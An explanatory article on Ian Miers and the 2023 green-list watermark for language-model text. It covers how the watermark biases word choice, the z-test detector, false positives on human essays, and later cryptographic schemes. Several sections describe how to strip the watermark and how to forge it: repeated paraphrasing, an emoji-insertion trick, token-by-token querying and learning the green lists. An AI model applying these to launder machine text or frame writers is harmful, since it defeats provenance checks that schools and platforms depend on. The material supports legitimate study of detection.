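# Ian Miers and the 2023 watermark for language model text

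## Who is Ian Miers, and how does the watermark he co-authored work?

Ian Miers is a cryptographer at the University of Maryland, known mainly for systems that make private payments possible on public blockchains. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote with five others, describes a way to mark text from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The method makes the model favour certain words, by an amount that readers should not notice. A short program can later count the favoured words and recognise the text. The hidden pattern is called a watermark, after the faint marks in banknote paper.

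The work appeared soon after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, when schools feared widespread machine-written homework and researchers worried about automated propaganda. There were two broad ways to tell machine text from human text. A post-hoc detector guesses from style whether a machine wrote a passage. A watermark is a signal that the company running the model must plant as the text is written. Miers has criticised a post-hoc detector and helped to design a watermark.

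### Career and remarks on AI text

Miers earned his doctorate at Johns Hopkins University in 2017, did postdoctoral research at Cornell Tech and is now an assistant professor at Maryland, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's faculty page *Miers, Ian*. His best-known work, on Zerocoin and Zerocash, dates from his student years. Bitcoin records every payment on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can download and read. Zerocoin let users exchange bitcoins for anonymous coins and redeem them later, which removed the visible link between a coin's earlier and later payments. Zerocash, published in 2014, let people pay one another directly while hiding the sender, the recipient and the amount. It relied on a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for convincing others that a statement is true (here, that a payment is valid) without revealing anything else.

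The Cato Institute's short biography, *Ian Miers*, lists him as a founding scientist of Zcash, Aleo and Bolt Labs, startups that have commercialised this research. Miers told UMIACS, Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies, that many cryptocurrencies are "like Twitter for your bank account". In 2024 he and his co-authors won a Test of Time award for Zerocash at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The award goes to papers 10 to 12 years old that have had a lasting influence.

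Miers's public record on AI is small. His one known remark on detecting AI text is about OpenAI's AI Text Classifier, a post-hoc detector. He called it "a sort of black box that nobody in the disciplinary process entirely understands", and added that it cannot give evidence and that nobody can cross-examine it. The quotation appears on his profile on Qwoted, a site that puts reporters in touch with experts, without a date or the name of the original article. The tool came out on 31 January 2023, so he cannot have made the remark before then. The ZK Podcast, a programme on zero-knowledge cryptography, also interviewed him about his career. Its show notes list topics including Zerocoin, anonymous credentials and the moderation of anonymous users, but nothing on AI.

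OpenAI's description of the classifier supports his complaint. The company trained a language model on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by a machine. The resulting classifier sorted any passage into one of five grades, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-written. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told the Associated Press, "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to" (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*).

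The tool was also inaccurate. On a deliberately challenging set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). If those rates held in a class where one essay in ten was AI-written, about three-quarters of the flagged essays would be students' own work. OpenAI warned against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

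### Who wrote the watermark paper

All six authors were at Maryland. John Kirchenbauer and Yuxin Wen were doctoral students, Jonas Geiping was a postdoctoral researcher, and Jonathan Katz, Miers and Tom Goldstein were faculty members. An asterisk marks Kirchenbauer and Geiping as equal contributors. The paper has no statement of who did what, so there is no basis for crediting any particular idea in it to Miers. Nothing in it confirms that the cryptographers supplied the hashing and the secret keys.

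The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Goldstein, who directs the University of Maryland's machine learning centre, discussed the work in the university's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools* and in a 2023 TWIML podcast interview, *Watermarking Large Language Models to Fight Plagiarism with Tom Goldstein*. Kirchenbauer presented the method at a paper-reading session that the AI company Arize hosted. Miers is not an author of the group's follow-up study on the watermark's reliability.

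### How a language model chooses a word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt and its own output so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities: the probability of token k is exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over the whole vocabulary, where l_k is the logit of token k.

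The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is e² (about 7.4) times as likely. Software then uses the probabilities to pick the next token. It may draw at random in proportion to them (multinomial sampling), always take the most likely token (greedy decoding), or extend several candidate sequences and keep the one with the best overall score (beam search).

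The choice of next token is freer in some texts than in others. Almost every writer continues "The quick brown fox" in the same way, and a standard line of computer code is just as predictable. Such steps have low entropy, meaning that one token is nearly certain. After "The weather today is", many continuations are reasonable, so entropy is high. A watermark that works through word choice can operate only where more than one token is reasonable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised this limit at the outset, because a person and a machine will often produce identical text when it is predictable.

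### The hard rule and the soft rule

The simplest version of the method divides the vocabulary into permitted and forbidden tokens, and draws the division afresh for each new token. The steps are these:

1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The software computes a hash of the previous token. A hash function turns an input into a scrambled number, and the same input always gives the same number.
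3. That number becomes the seed, or starting point, of a random number generator. The generator's output looks random, but anyone who starts it from the same seed gets the same sequence.
4. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list of equal size.
5. The software draws the next token from the green list only.

TRAILS's *A Watermark for Chatbots Can Expose Text Written By AI* relays an example from Goldstein. After the word "beautiful", the split might put "flower" on the green list and "orchid" on the red, so a watermarked model would favour "flower". The phrase looks ordinary to a reader, but over a few dozen tokens, watermarked text contains more green tokens than ordinary writing almost ever would.

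The hash means that checking a text later takes little computation. The split depends only on the previous token, which is in the text, so a checker can rebuild every green list without the model or the prompt. A passage copied from a longer answer still carries the pattern, since each token's colour depends on the token before it.

Banning half the vocabulary outright can force the model to write the wrong word. In many texts "Obama" follows "Barack" almost every time, but in some splits "Obama" will be red, and the hard rule then forbids it. Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki met a related problem in 2017, when they hid messages in text by restricting a model to one block of its vocabulary at each step. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cited the resulting loss of quality as a reason to avoid fixed bans.

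Their answer was the soft rule, which forbids no tokens. The software adds a constant, δ (delta), only to the logits of green tokens, then applies softmax and picks a token as before. A second parameter, γ (gamma), sets the share of the vocabulary that is green. The hard rule is the limiting case in which γ is one half and δ grows without bound.

Because softmax works on differences between logits, adding δ multiplies the odds of any green token against any red token by e^δ. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. The effect then depends on how close the contest was:

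- When the choice is wholly open and γ = 0.5, the green half and the red half start at even odds. The odds become 7.4 to 1, and the next token is green about 88% of the time.
- When a red word has a probability of 0.99, it starts at 99 to 1 against everything else. Even if every rival is green, the odds fall only to about 13 to 1, and the word keeps a probability of about 0.93.
- When a red word has a probability of 0.7 and all its rivals are green, its probability drops to about 0.24. Here the watermark does overturn the model's preference.

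The model therefore still writes "Obama" nearly every time, but when either of two adjectives would fit, it usually picks the green one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is higher when a language model rates a text as less likely. They noted that the soft rule raises perplexity, and so lowers measured quality, except when all tokens are equally likely or only one is possible.

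Beam search further reduces the trade-off between watermark strength and text quality. Because it compares whole sequences, it can find wordings that are both natural and rich in green tokens, while choosing one token at a time might sacrifice one for the other. In the Maryland experiments, a strong watermark barely raised perplexity when beam search used eight candidate sequences.

### How the detector tests a text

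The detector starts from a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the evidence has to overcome: whoever produced the text did so with no knowledge of the colour rule. On that hypothesis each token is green with probability γ, simply by luck. A text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test statistic is

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

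The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues typically used a threshold of z > 4, which has an expected false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Under the hard rule, which makes every token green, 16 tokens are enough to reach z = 4 when γ is one half.

Detection under the soft rule takes more text, and how much more depends on the text's entropy. If entropy is so low that only 60% of a passage's tokens are green when γ is 0.5, then z = 0.2√T, and the detector needs 400 tokens to reach a z of 4. Open-ended prose has higher entropy, so it needs far fewer tokens.

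In the paper's opening example, Miers and his co-authors set γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 and gave the same prompt to a model with and without the watermark. The output without the watermark had 56 tokens and scored z = 0.31, which corresponds to 15 green tokens when 14 are expected by chance. The watermarked output had 36 tokens, of which 28 were green when 9 are expected by chance. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 2.6, so z = 19/2.6, or about 7.3. The paper's figure lists 7.4, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

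"A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives a p-value of 6×10⁻¹⁴ beside the score. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. This one matches a normal approximation, which is usual for such counts but inaccurate this far into the tail for a short text. The exact binomial probability of 28 or more green tokens out of 36 is about 5×10⁻¹¹. That is several hundred times larger, but still only about one chance in 20 billion.

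The sample's 28 green tokens were also a little lucky. With these settings, even a completely open choice of token comes out green only 71% of the time, which would give an average of between 25 and 26 green tokens in a passage of that length.

Detection requires only γ and the hashing procedure, not δ. A company could therefore use the same detector even if it favored green words strongly in essays and weakly in computer code, or turned the watermark on only for accounts that behave suspiciously.

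### Public and secret-key detection

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described two ways to run the scheme. In the public mode, the company publishes the hash function and the random number generator. A school or a social network can then test any text on its own computer without asking the company or loading the model. But anyone can compute the colours, including a person who wants to swap green words for red ones.

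In the private mode the colours also depend on a secret key, a random number that only the company holds, so an evader no longer knows which words to replace. But testing now has to go through the company, typically through an online service. An attacker could learn which words matter by submitting many slight variants of one passage to that service and comparing the answers. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" therefore advises operators to monitor the queries.

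The choice between the two modes matters for Miers's complaint about the OpenAI classifier. If a style classifier flags a student's essay, the only evidence is a grade such as "likely", and the people who built the tool could not say what produced it. With a public watermark, the student's side can repeat the whole calculation by rebuilding the green list for each token and checking the count. They can also argue about whether γT is the right expectation for this essay. The p-value has a definite meaning that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the prose. The stated false-positive rates also differ greatly. Among 100,000 human essays, the threshold of z > 4 implies about 3 false accusations, while the classifier's 9% implies 9,000. However, OpenAI measured its figure on real texts, while the watermark's figure follows from assumptions about chance that real texts may not fully meet.

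The private mode loses much of this advantage. The arithmetic is the same, but only the key holder can do it, so a disciplinary panel must either obtain the key or trust the company's result. Without the key, the panel again faces a black box, though one that an independent examiner could in principle inspect.

Even a public test does not by itself give a panel the probability that a machine wrote an essay. On 25 January 2023 Goldstein announced on Twitter that the team had detected 23 watermarked words with "99.999999999994% confidence", in a post that Digital Trends reproduced. That figure is 100% minus the p-value of 6×10⁻¹⁴, which is the probability that chance alone would produce so many green words. To work out the probability that a machine produced them, a panel would also need to know how common watermarked text is among the essays it sees. The distinction hardly matters with a p-value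 this small, but it can matter near the threshold. If only one essay in 10,000 carried the watermark, a rule of z > 4 would flag about three watermarked essays for every one written by an honest student, even if it missed none.

The null hypothesis is that the text was written without knowledge of the rule, so a person with the public detector could also get a high score by choosing green words on purpose. Even when a high score is sound, it shows only that the words came from a watermarked model. The panel would still have to ask whether the student requested a whole essay or help with a clumsy paragraph.

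## How reliably does the watermark detect machine text, and where does it fail?

The green-list watermark works very well on long, unedited prose. In the original experiments, the detector caught more than 98% of watermarked passages of about 150 words and flagged almost no human-written ones. Detection is much less reliable when the text is short, predictable or reworded. The false-positive rate on real human writing can also be far higher than the theoretical rate unless the detector handles repeated phrases properly.

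### The 2023 experiments

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, an openly available model that is tiny by current standards. They took random news-like passages from C4, a large collection of web text, removed the end of each and had the model write a new one. The original endings served as the human-written comparison. They generated about 500 outputs of roughly 200 tokens for each setting.

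A larger model, OPT-2.7B, judged the quality of the outputs by perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that the judging model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to choose among five equally likely ones. With γ = 0.5, random sampling and a threshold of z = 4, the results were:

| δ | Watermarked texts detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no watermark) | – | 5.1 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 5.4 |
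| 2 | 98.4% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 9.1 |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 removed most of the misses and increased perplexity modestly. Raising it further to 5 increased the detection rate by about one percentage point but reduced quality much more.

Other tests found little or no loss of quality. On short factual questions, two larger models lost less than four percentage points of accuracy with the δ = 2 watermark. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) found no perceptible loss on ordinary language tasks with Llama 2 7B-chat in *Mark My Words*, a benchmark from Berkeley, and needed fewer than 100 tokens to detect the watermark.

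The evidence on false positives was weaker. The text of the 2023 paper reports none in its error tables, but a table caption gives the number as at most one per run. Either way, 500 human texts are too few to check a theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of them.

The 98% figure also depends on the kind of text. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, gave a chat model 1,000 everyday instructions and set the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000. The detector caught 41% of the answers at δ = 2 and 88% at δ = 4.

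### Code, quotations and memorised text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked out how the number of green tokens depends on the openness of the model's choices. They measured openness by a quantity they named spike entropy:

S = Σ p / (1 + mp).

The sum runs over the vocabulary, p is each token's probability, and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, S is about 0.57 when one token is certain and close to 1 when all tokens are equally likely.

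Their theorem gives a minimum for the expected number of green tokens, and this minimum rises in proportion to the average spike entropy. If every token is certain, the minimum falls to γT, the number expected by chance, and the watermark can't be detected.

In the paper's worked example with these settings, the outputs had an average spike entropy of 0.807, for which the theorem predicts at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The observed average was 159.5, and a text needs just over 128 to pass z = 4, so an output of typical entropy passes easily. The detector missed only outputs in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, where the text is most predictable.

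Many of these misses were passages the model had memorised. In one example, the watermarked model was prompted with the start of a sports report and reproduced the rest almost word for word. The passage scored z = −1.13, meaning it had slightly fewer green tokens than expected by chance. In a sense the detector was right, since a journalist had written those words. Detection fails in the same way when a model quotes a law or a poem.

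Computer code is a more serious gap, because people often want to know whether a machine wrote it. In *CATMARK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the green-list watermark on two standard sets of Python problems with a 14-billion-parameter coding model. With false positives under 5%, the detector caught 21.3% of the outputs on one set and 10.4% on the other. Their own variant, which marks only the tokens where several choices are plausible, raised these figures to 82.9% and 67.2%. But its detector has to run a language model to find those tokens, so it loses one of the main advantages of the 2023 design, which is detection without running a model.

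### False positives on human writing

The z-test treats each token's colour as an independent draw, but the colour is fixed by the token and the one before it. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that repeats the name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned that such repetition could make the test flag human text as machine-written. Their preferred remedy was to count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

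Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with each of ten secret keys, a million tests for each setting. The plain z-test flagged far more human text than the theory predicts. One article about a genus of insects contained a long run of repeated formatting tokens and received a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence of a watermark. When the researchers used exact binomial probabilities and ignored repeats, the false positive rates matched the theory.

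Their result helps to explain the high false-positive rates in a study of student essays. In *DUPE*, Weichert and Dimobi (2024) ran the watermark detector on 212 undergraduate papers from the University of Michigan, written between 2004 and 2009. The paper's table gives an average false-positive rate of 20.96%, while its discussion gives 11.73% and does not explain the difference. The table's figures for each subject add up to 43 essays, or 20.3%. Weichert and Dimobi concluded that the watermark fails because it assumes that people use all words equally often.

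The threshold is part of the explanation. Weichert and Dimobi flagged any essay with a p-value below 5%, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of about 1.6 instead of 4. Even a perfect test would flag about 11 of 212 human essays at that threshold. They compared their false positive rate with the Maryland group's 1 in 100,000, which requires a far stricter threshold.

Repetition probably explains many of the other 32 essays, which the threshold does not account for. A rare word and a frequent one have the same chance of landing on a green list, so the test does not need all words to be equally common. But English essays often repeat pairs such as "of the". If a key makes several of the most common pairs green, a plain count of green words will be high in many essays at once, and another key might give a much lower rate. Weichert and Dimobi did not report results at z > 4, so their study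 cannot show how often the recommended detector would flag an honest student's essay.

### What rewriting does to the watermark

The 2023 paper's threat model covers an attacker who knows that a text is watermarked and may change it in any way. In private mode, the attacker lacks the key and can query the detector only a limited number of times. The paper also assumes that any unwatermarked model available to the attacker is weaker than the watermarked one. The defence therefore succeeds if removing the watermark leaves text no better than the weaker model could have written. Thorough rewriting by hand falls outside this threat model. The watermark also cannot reveal that a student wrote a new essay from a machine's outline, since it marks only words.

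The watermark can still be detected after light editing. Suppose a 1,000-token text is entirely green, with γ = 0.5, and an attacker who knows the colour rule changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn at most two tokens red: the new token and the one after it. At least 600 tokens therefore stay green, and z is still at least about 6.3.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested an attacker without the key, who used a smaller model, T5-Large, to replace randomly chosen words. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.988 when the attacker replaced 10% of the tokens, and to 0.838 at 50%. The replacements also made the prose worse, doubling its perplexity at 10% and more than quadrupling it at 50%.

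A modern language model can rephrase whole paragraphs fluently, which is less clumsy than replacing words one at a time. The group's follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), tested this by having GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model rewrite watermarked passages. For passages of about 200 tokens, AUC fell from above 0.999 to between roughly 0.85 and 0.95. With 600 tokens, it stayed above 0.9.

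They also asked 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand while keeping the meaning, and offered gift certificates for the best attempts. The students were better at removing it than the machines, but the detector could still recognise their versions after about 800 tokens on average, or some 600 words, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

The watermark survives because paraphrases usually keep some phrases from the original. If the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε), where ε measures the remaining excess, the detector needs about

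T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

tokens. With γ = 0.25, a requirement of 800 tokens corresponds to a green share of about 32%, compared with 25% by chance. Because ε is squared, an attacker who halves the excess makes the detector need four times as much text. An essay might be long enough for that, but an email or a social media post would not.

Soheil Feizi's group, also at Maryland, tested a more persistent attack in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). They rewrote watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens several times, and detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. Human raters judged that about 70% of the rewritten passages preserved the content well and that 89% were well written.

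These results are compatible with the follow-up's. Feizi's group used shorter passages and repeated rewriting, and reported detection at a fixed false-positive rate. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones far too lax to justify an accusation, so a detector can have a good AUC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold.

### The Maryland dispute over whether detection is possible

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that every detector faces a mathematical limit. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Since a detector's alarm goes off for some particular set of texts, its detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. It follows that

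AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. To reach 0.9, TV must be at least 0.55. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" predicts that TV will shrink as models get better at imitating people. Its experiments with small models support this, but nobody can measure TV directly for realistic text.

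A third Maryland group, which included Furong Huang, replied within weeks. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the formula but pointed out that a detector may have more than one sample. As the number of independent samples from the same source grows, their combined TV approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the difference between human and machine writing in a single sample, so halving that difference quadruples the number needed.

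The two results do not contradict each other. In practice, the disagreement is about how much text an investigator will have. A platform can collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher may have a single essay, as the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes. Real detectors also fall short of what an ideal detector could do. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) describes post-hoc detectors that score near the top on standard benchmarks but fail on new subjects or new language models.

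This argument applies differently to watermarked text because a watermark is designed to increase TV. In the worked case above, the watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200. Human texts should average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the two groups hardly overlap, even if the machine's style is very human. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that their limit can be close to 1 for a watermarked model. They object that paraphrasing reduces TV again, because the paraphrasing model chooses its words without using the green lists.

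### Forged watermarks

An attacker may also want to put a company's watermark on text its model never wrote, which is called spoofing. Feizi's group showed that an outsider without the key could learn enough about the green lists from a model's outputs to help a person write such text. The forgeries nearly always scored higher than genuine watermarked text. Someone could use them to make it seem that a company's model had produced abusive material, or to frame a writer.

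The 2023 scheme's green lists are particularly easy to learn because each depends on only one previous token. Lists that depend on several tokens are harder to learn, but each edited word then changes more of the lists that follow, which makes the watermark easier to remove. In *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) still treat forgery and removal as open threats, and advise using a positive result as one piece of evidence, not as proof of authorship.

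### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are less favourable than the group's follow-up. In *VOW* (2026), rewriting by GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the AUC of green-list watermarks more than earlier work had reported. The paper limits its claims for watermark evidence to relatively intact text. In *AliMark* (2026), the detector separated unedited watermarked text perfectly, but its performance fell sharply after paraphrasing. Google's SynthID watermark also weakened. Another design that counts green tokens, from *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), had detection rates of 34.9% and 57.0% on two models after a single paraphrase.

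Tamim and Khan (2026) report the harshest result in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, where they asked whether watermark evidence would satisfy an American court. At z = 4, they detected the green-list watermark in only 9 of 30 unedited texts, and the detector missed all 100 valid paraphrases of those nine. The sample is small, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model they used may not represent commercial systems. None of their 237 paraphrased human texts triggered a false alarm.

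Tamim and Khan also report results from WaterPark, a larger 2025 comparison by Liang and colleagues. Under the same attack, detection of the green-list watermark was 85.8% on OPT, the model family used in the original experiments, but 33.4% on the newer LLaMA 3. One pass through ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for all ten watermarks tested. The method may therefore have looked more reliable in the original experiments because they used OPT, and a provider would need to measure detection on its own model before relying on the 2023 figures.

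## How does it differ from watermarks built on cryptographic definitions?

The green-list watermark makes some words more likely, and its designers then measured how much this reduced the text's quality. Cryptographers usually start by defining what an attacker may do and must not achieve, then prove that a design meets the definition, usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Since 2023, several groups have built watermarks for language models this way. They can prove that their watermarks do not degrade the text, but their designs tend to withstand less editing or require more computation.

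Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, credit the Maryland paper with the first language-model watermark to have any formal guarantees. They object that the watermark works by noticeably changing the distribution of the model's text. A user who compares many outputs can tell the marked model from the unmarked one. The quality may therefore differ too, and they doubt that a company would knowingly degrade a leading model.

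### Aaronson's scheme for OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed a watermark in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI. He first described it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that November, two months before the Maryland paper appeared. A model normally uses random numbers to draw its next token. Aaronson's scheme keeps the model's probabilities the same but replaces the random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom function that uses a secret key. Without the key, no practical test can distinguish this output from true randomness.

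Aaronson gave the exact rule in an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token, the function takes that token and the few before it, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives the candidate a probability of p, the candidate's score is r^(1/p). The software picks the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.75 and "warm" a probability of 0.25. Their scores are r_sunny^(4/3) and r_warm^4, so "sunny" wins whenever r_sunny is greater than r_warm³. For any given r_warm, the chance that "warm" wins is r_warm³, which averages 1/4 over all values of r_warm from 0 to 1. "Warm" therefore appears a quarter of the time and "sunny" three-quarters of the time, matching the model's probabilities. The same holds for any number of tokens and any probabilities.

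The detector does not need p, so it needs neither the prompt nor the model. It recomputes r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unwatermarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token adds 1 on average. The watermark favours tokens with a high r, which raises the average to about 1.4 in the example above and to 1.5 for an even choice between two tokens. A token the model was certain to choose still adds only 1 on average, so this scheme also fails on predictable text.

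Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token and with the logarithm of the required confidence. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, while reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles it. OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were usually enough for it.

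The scheme's main weakness is repetition. The same preceding words always give the same values of r, so a prompt always produces the same answer unless the software adds some true randomness, which weakens the signal. Christ and colleagues point out that the marked text looks exactly like the model's own only if no two outputs share a run of tokens long enough to determine r. Aaronson used sequences of five tokens, so four shared tokens are enough to break this condition, and ordinary phrases of that length recur often.

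### The undetectable scheme

The definition in "Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" removes this exception. A tester without the key may send any prompts, choose each one based on earlier answers, and also query the unmarked model. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the watermarked model from the unmarked one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Such a watermark therefore cannot harm quality in any way that a computer could efficiently measure, because that measurement would distinguish the two models.

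Two other requirements limit the detector's errors. Soundness means that it almost never flags text written without knowledge of the key. Completeness means that it almost always recognises the model's output if the text has enough entropy.

These goals are easier to meet if the amount of computation does not matter. In the longer version of the paper, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) describe a simple scheme in which the model generates complete answers until a keyed hash of one begins with a set number of zeros. To keep false positives at one in a million, the model would have to generate about a million answers for each one it delivered.

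Their main scheme marks the text as the model writes it:

1. The software encodes each token as a string of bits, so that the model chooses one bit at a time. GPT-4's 100,277 tokens need 17 bits each.
2. The model draws the first bits with true randomness, while the software keeps track of how much entropy they have used.
3. Once the total passes a threshold, the opening is so unusual that another answer is very unlikely to begin in the same way. The software then uses it as a seed.
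4. For each later bit, a keyed pseudorandom function turns the seed and the bit's position into a number u between 0 and 1. The software writes a 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise writes a 0.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a 1, u falls below 0.7 seventy per cent of the time, so the probabilities do not change. Seeds almost never repeat, so the values of u do not recur across answers. The detector tries possible seeds until one gives the rest of the text an unusually high score. As in Aaronson's scheme, ordinary text scores an average of 1 per step, and each step here is one bit. Marked text scores an average of 1 + 0.69H per bit, where H is the entropy of the choice in bits.

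The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The proof makes no assumptions about the model or the kind of text. However, detection requires an amount of entropy proportional to the square root of the text's length. A text four times as long needs twice the entropy but normally contains about four times as much, so in practice a long enough text has enough entropy for detection.

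The scheme tolerates scattered edits less well than the green-list rule does. It can recognise an excerpt because the software picks a new seed at intervals, but the excerpt must include an unbroken stretch with enough entropy. If an editor changes one word in a seed, the detector can no longer recompute the values of u that depend on it, whereas changing a word under the green-list rule affects the colours of at most two tokens. Detection also takes more computation. A 500-token answer has 8,500 bits, and the published algorithm treats every earlier stretch as a possible seed, which makes about 36 million candidates. An engineer could reduce that number, for example by allowing seeds to start and end only between tokens.

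Some of these limits apply to every undetectable watermark. No such scheme can mark a very predictable answer, because that answer appears so often that a tester would notice any change in its frequency. Christ and colleagues also proved that users can always remove an undetectable watermark if they can specify how the model's answer begins. They use one query per token, adding each new token to the opening before requesting the next. Each reply is too short to carry a mark, and the finished text follows the original model's distribution.

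A simpler trick works against both the green-list watermark and Aaronson's scheme. The user asks the model to put an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. This keeps the words but removes the sequences that determined the pseudorandom choices.

### Surviving edits without changing the text

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-Free Watermarks for Language Models*, traded a weaker guarantee about the text for more robustness. Their scheme keeps a long secret list of random numbers and starts each answer at a random point in it. The detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the list, allowing for inserted and deleted words. The numbers do not depend on neighbouring words, so an edit does not change the numbers that follow.

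The scheme is distortion-free, which means that any single answer, averaged over the secret key, has the same probability as it would without the watermark. However, answers that use the same part of the list are correlated, which a user may notice. A list of n numbers also allows at most n different answers to a prompt. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, name limited variety and slow detection as the main drawbacks of this approach. Their practical scheme allows exponentially many outputs and is faster to check. They also give a separate theoretical construction that is undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

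Pseudorandom error-correcting codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, offer a way to make a watermark both undetectable and robust. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some bits have changed. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded message also looks random to anyone without the key.

The software can then use the encoded bits to choose the bits of the text. Suppose the next bit of text should be 1 with probability 0.7. If the code bit is 1, the software always writes 1; if the code bit is 0, it writes 1 with probability 0.4. Code bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall probability of writing 1 is still 0.7, but the text now resembles the codeword. Where one value was nearly certain, the text often differs from the codeword, and an editor's changes add more errors. The decoder can handle a limited number of errors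 from either source.

Golowich and Moitra (2024) sought undetectable watermarks that survive when an adversary chooses how to insert, delete or replace a constant fraction of the text. Earlier guarantees covered only random changes. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* applies a pseudorandom code to the random starting point of an image generator. In its experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the watermark was robust and preserved image quality.

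### Public detection, repeated queries and forgery

All these schemes rely on a shared secret, so whoever can detect the watermark can also insert it. The green-list watermark's public mode has the same weakness. Aaronson said on the AXRP podcast in April 2023 that he would like a scheme in which anyone could check for the watermark but only the company could insert it, though he did not know how to build one.

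By October 2023, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues had a solution based on digital signatures, described in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Their software hides a signature in the text by rejection sampling, in which the model rewrites a short stretch until its hash matches the next bit of the signature. Each bit takes about two attempts on average. A signature has hundreds of bits, so the text must contain hundreds of stretches where several wordings are plausible.

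This scheme would let a student's representative check a result independently, as the green-list watermark's public mode does, but without also letting them forge the mark. Someone trying to evade detection could still run the check and keep editing the text until the check no longer found the mark.

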